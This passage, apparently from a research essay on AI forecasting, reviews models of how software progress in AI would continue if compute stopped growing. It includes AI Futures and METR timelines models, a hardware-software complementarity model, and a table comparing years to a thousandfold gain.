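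On fixed hardware, the outcome depends on whether taste improves faster than new ideas become harder to find. With the settings of Eli Lifland, one of the model's authors, taste improves faster in about 38% of simulations, and progress then speeds up without more chips. In some of the other simulations, progress fades until the company gets more compute.

*Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) describes a later version that simulates the leading company's training run. Earlier versions applied new software to the AI researchers immediately, although a company has to train a new model before it benefits from a better training method. The change makes very fast progress less likely and lets users test policies that reduce the compute available for AI development.

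The authors increasingly doubt that a single amount of effective training compute determines what a model can do, and their website now shows the Epoch Capabilities Index by default. They also assume that data improves in step with algorithms. This assumption is a serious weakness when modeling a hardware stop, since better data may be one of the easiest kinds of software progress to continue on fixed chips.

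METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) removes much of this detail and reaches broadly similar conclusions. Even if compute and software continue at their current rates, its estimates of the software gain by 2035 range from a thousandfold to 100-million-fold. Its simulations produce late dates mainly when ideas quickly become harder to find or AI takes over research tasks slowly. How to measure software progress remains one of its two main uncertainties.

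#### Hardware and software as complements

The models so far multiply software by training compute, so a tenfold improvement in software can always make up for a tenfold reduction in compute. Growiec, Jabłońska and Parteka (2024), in *Hardware and Software*, doubt that this substitution can continue indefinitely. These economists model the whole economy and use both words more broadly than usual. Hardware is everything that performs physical action, including machines, muscles and computers, and software is the instructions, whether from a program or a person's brain.

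In their model, production needs both physical resources and instructions, and the elasticity of substitution between them is below 1. Better instructions can save physical resources, but only up to a point. For example, a better route plan helps a delivery company, but even with a perfect plan, the company can't deliver many more parcels with the same vans.

They also describe a link between hardware and software outside research. Copying a program costs almost nothing, so companies can keep adding copies until they run out of computers. The amount of software in use therefore tends to grow in proportion to compute. If the stock of chips stopped growing, a company could still improve its programs, but it could run more copies only by reducing the compute each copy needs.

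Their US data for 1968 to 2019 show software, in this broad sense, growing faster than hardware. If the two really are complements, hardware should gradually become the scarcer input. But we can learn little from this about how software research would respond to a chip shortage, because they take the rate of technological progress as given. Their hardware also includes things like vans and factories, which could keep growing if chip production stopped. Their work is most useful as a warning that a thousandfold gain in effective compute might produce far less than a thousandfold gain in what people get from computers.

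### The same hardware stop with different links

The next table applies several of these links to the same scenario, in which compute stops growing when software is improving threefold a year. The rows for experiment compute use Whitfill, Snodin and Becker's equation, where a larger β means that ideas get harder to find at a faster rate. The rows for AI researchers use the simple loop that Eth and Davidson describe, with AI doing all the research from the start.

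| What drives software after the stop | Years to a thousandfold gain |
|---|---|
| AI researchers, r = 1.2 | 3.7 |
| Nothing changes | 6.3 |
| AI researchers, r = 0.7 | 39 |
| Only improvements that don't depend on scale (12% of past doublings) | 52 |
| Experiment compute alone, β = 0.5 | 56 |
| Experiment compute alone, β = 1 | about 900 |

The two rows for AI researchers leave out the jump in speed that their arrival would probably bring, so both could understate the pace of progress. The rows for experiment compute leave out all research labour, so they understate progress if extra thinking can replace even some experiments. None of the rows includes a limit on how good software can get.

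Past growth rates can't show which row is closest to the truth, because every row starts from the same threefold growth. It makes more sense to give each link a probability and report the whole range of dates than to choose one link and report a precise year. A forecaster should also model training compute and experiment compute separately, because a cap on the size of training runs could leave experiment compute growing, while a fixed stock of chips would limit both.
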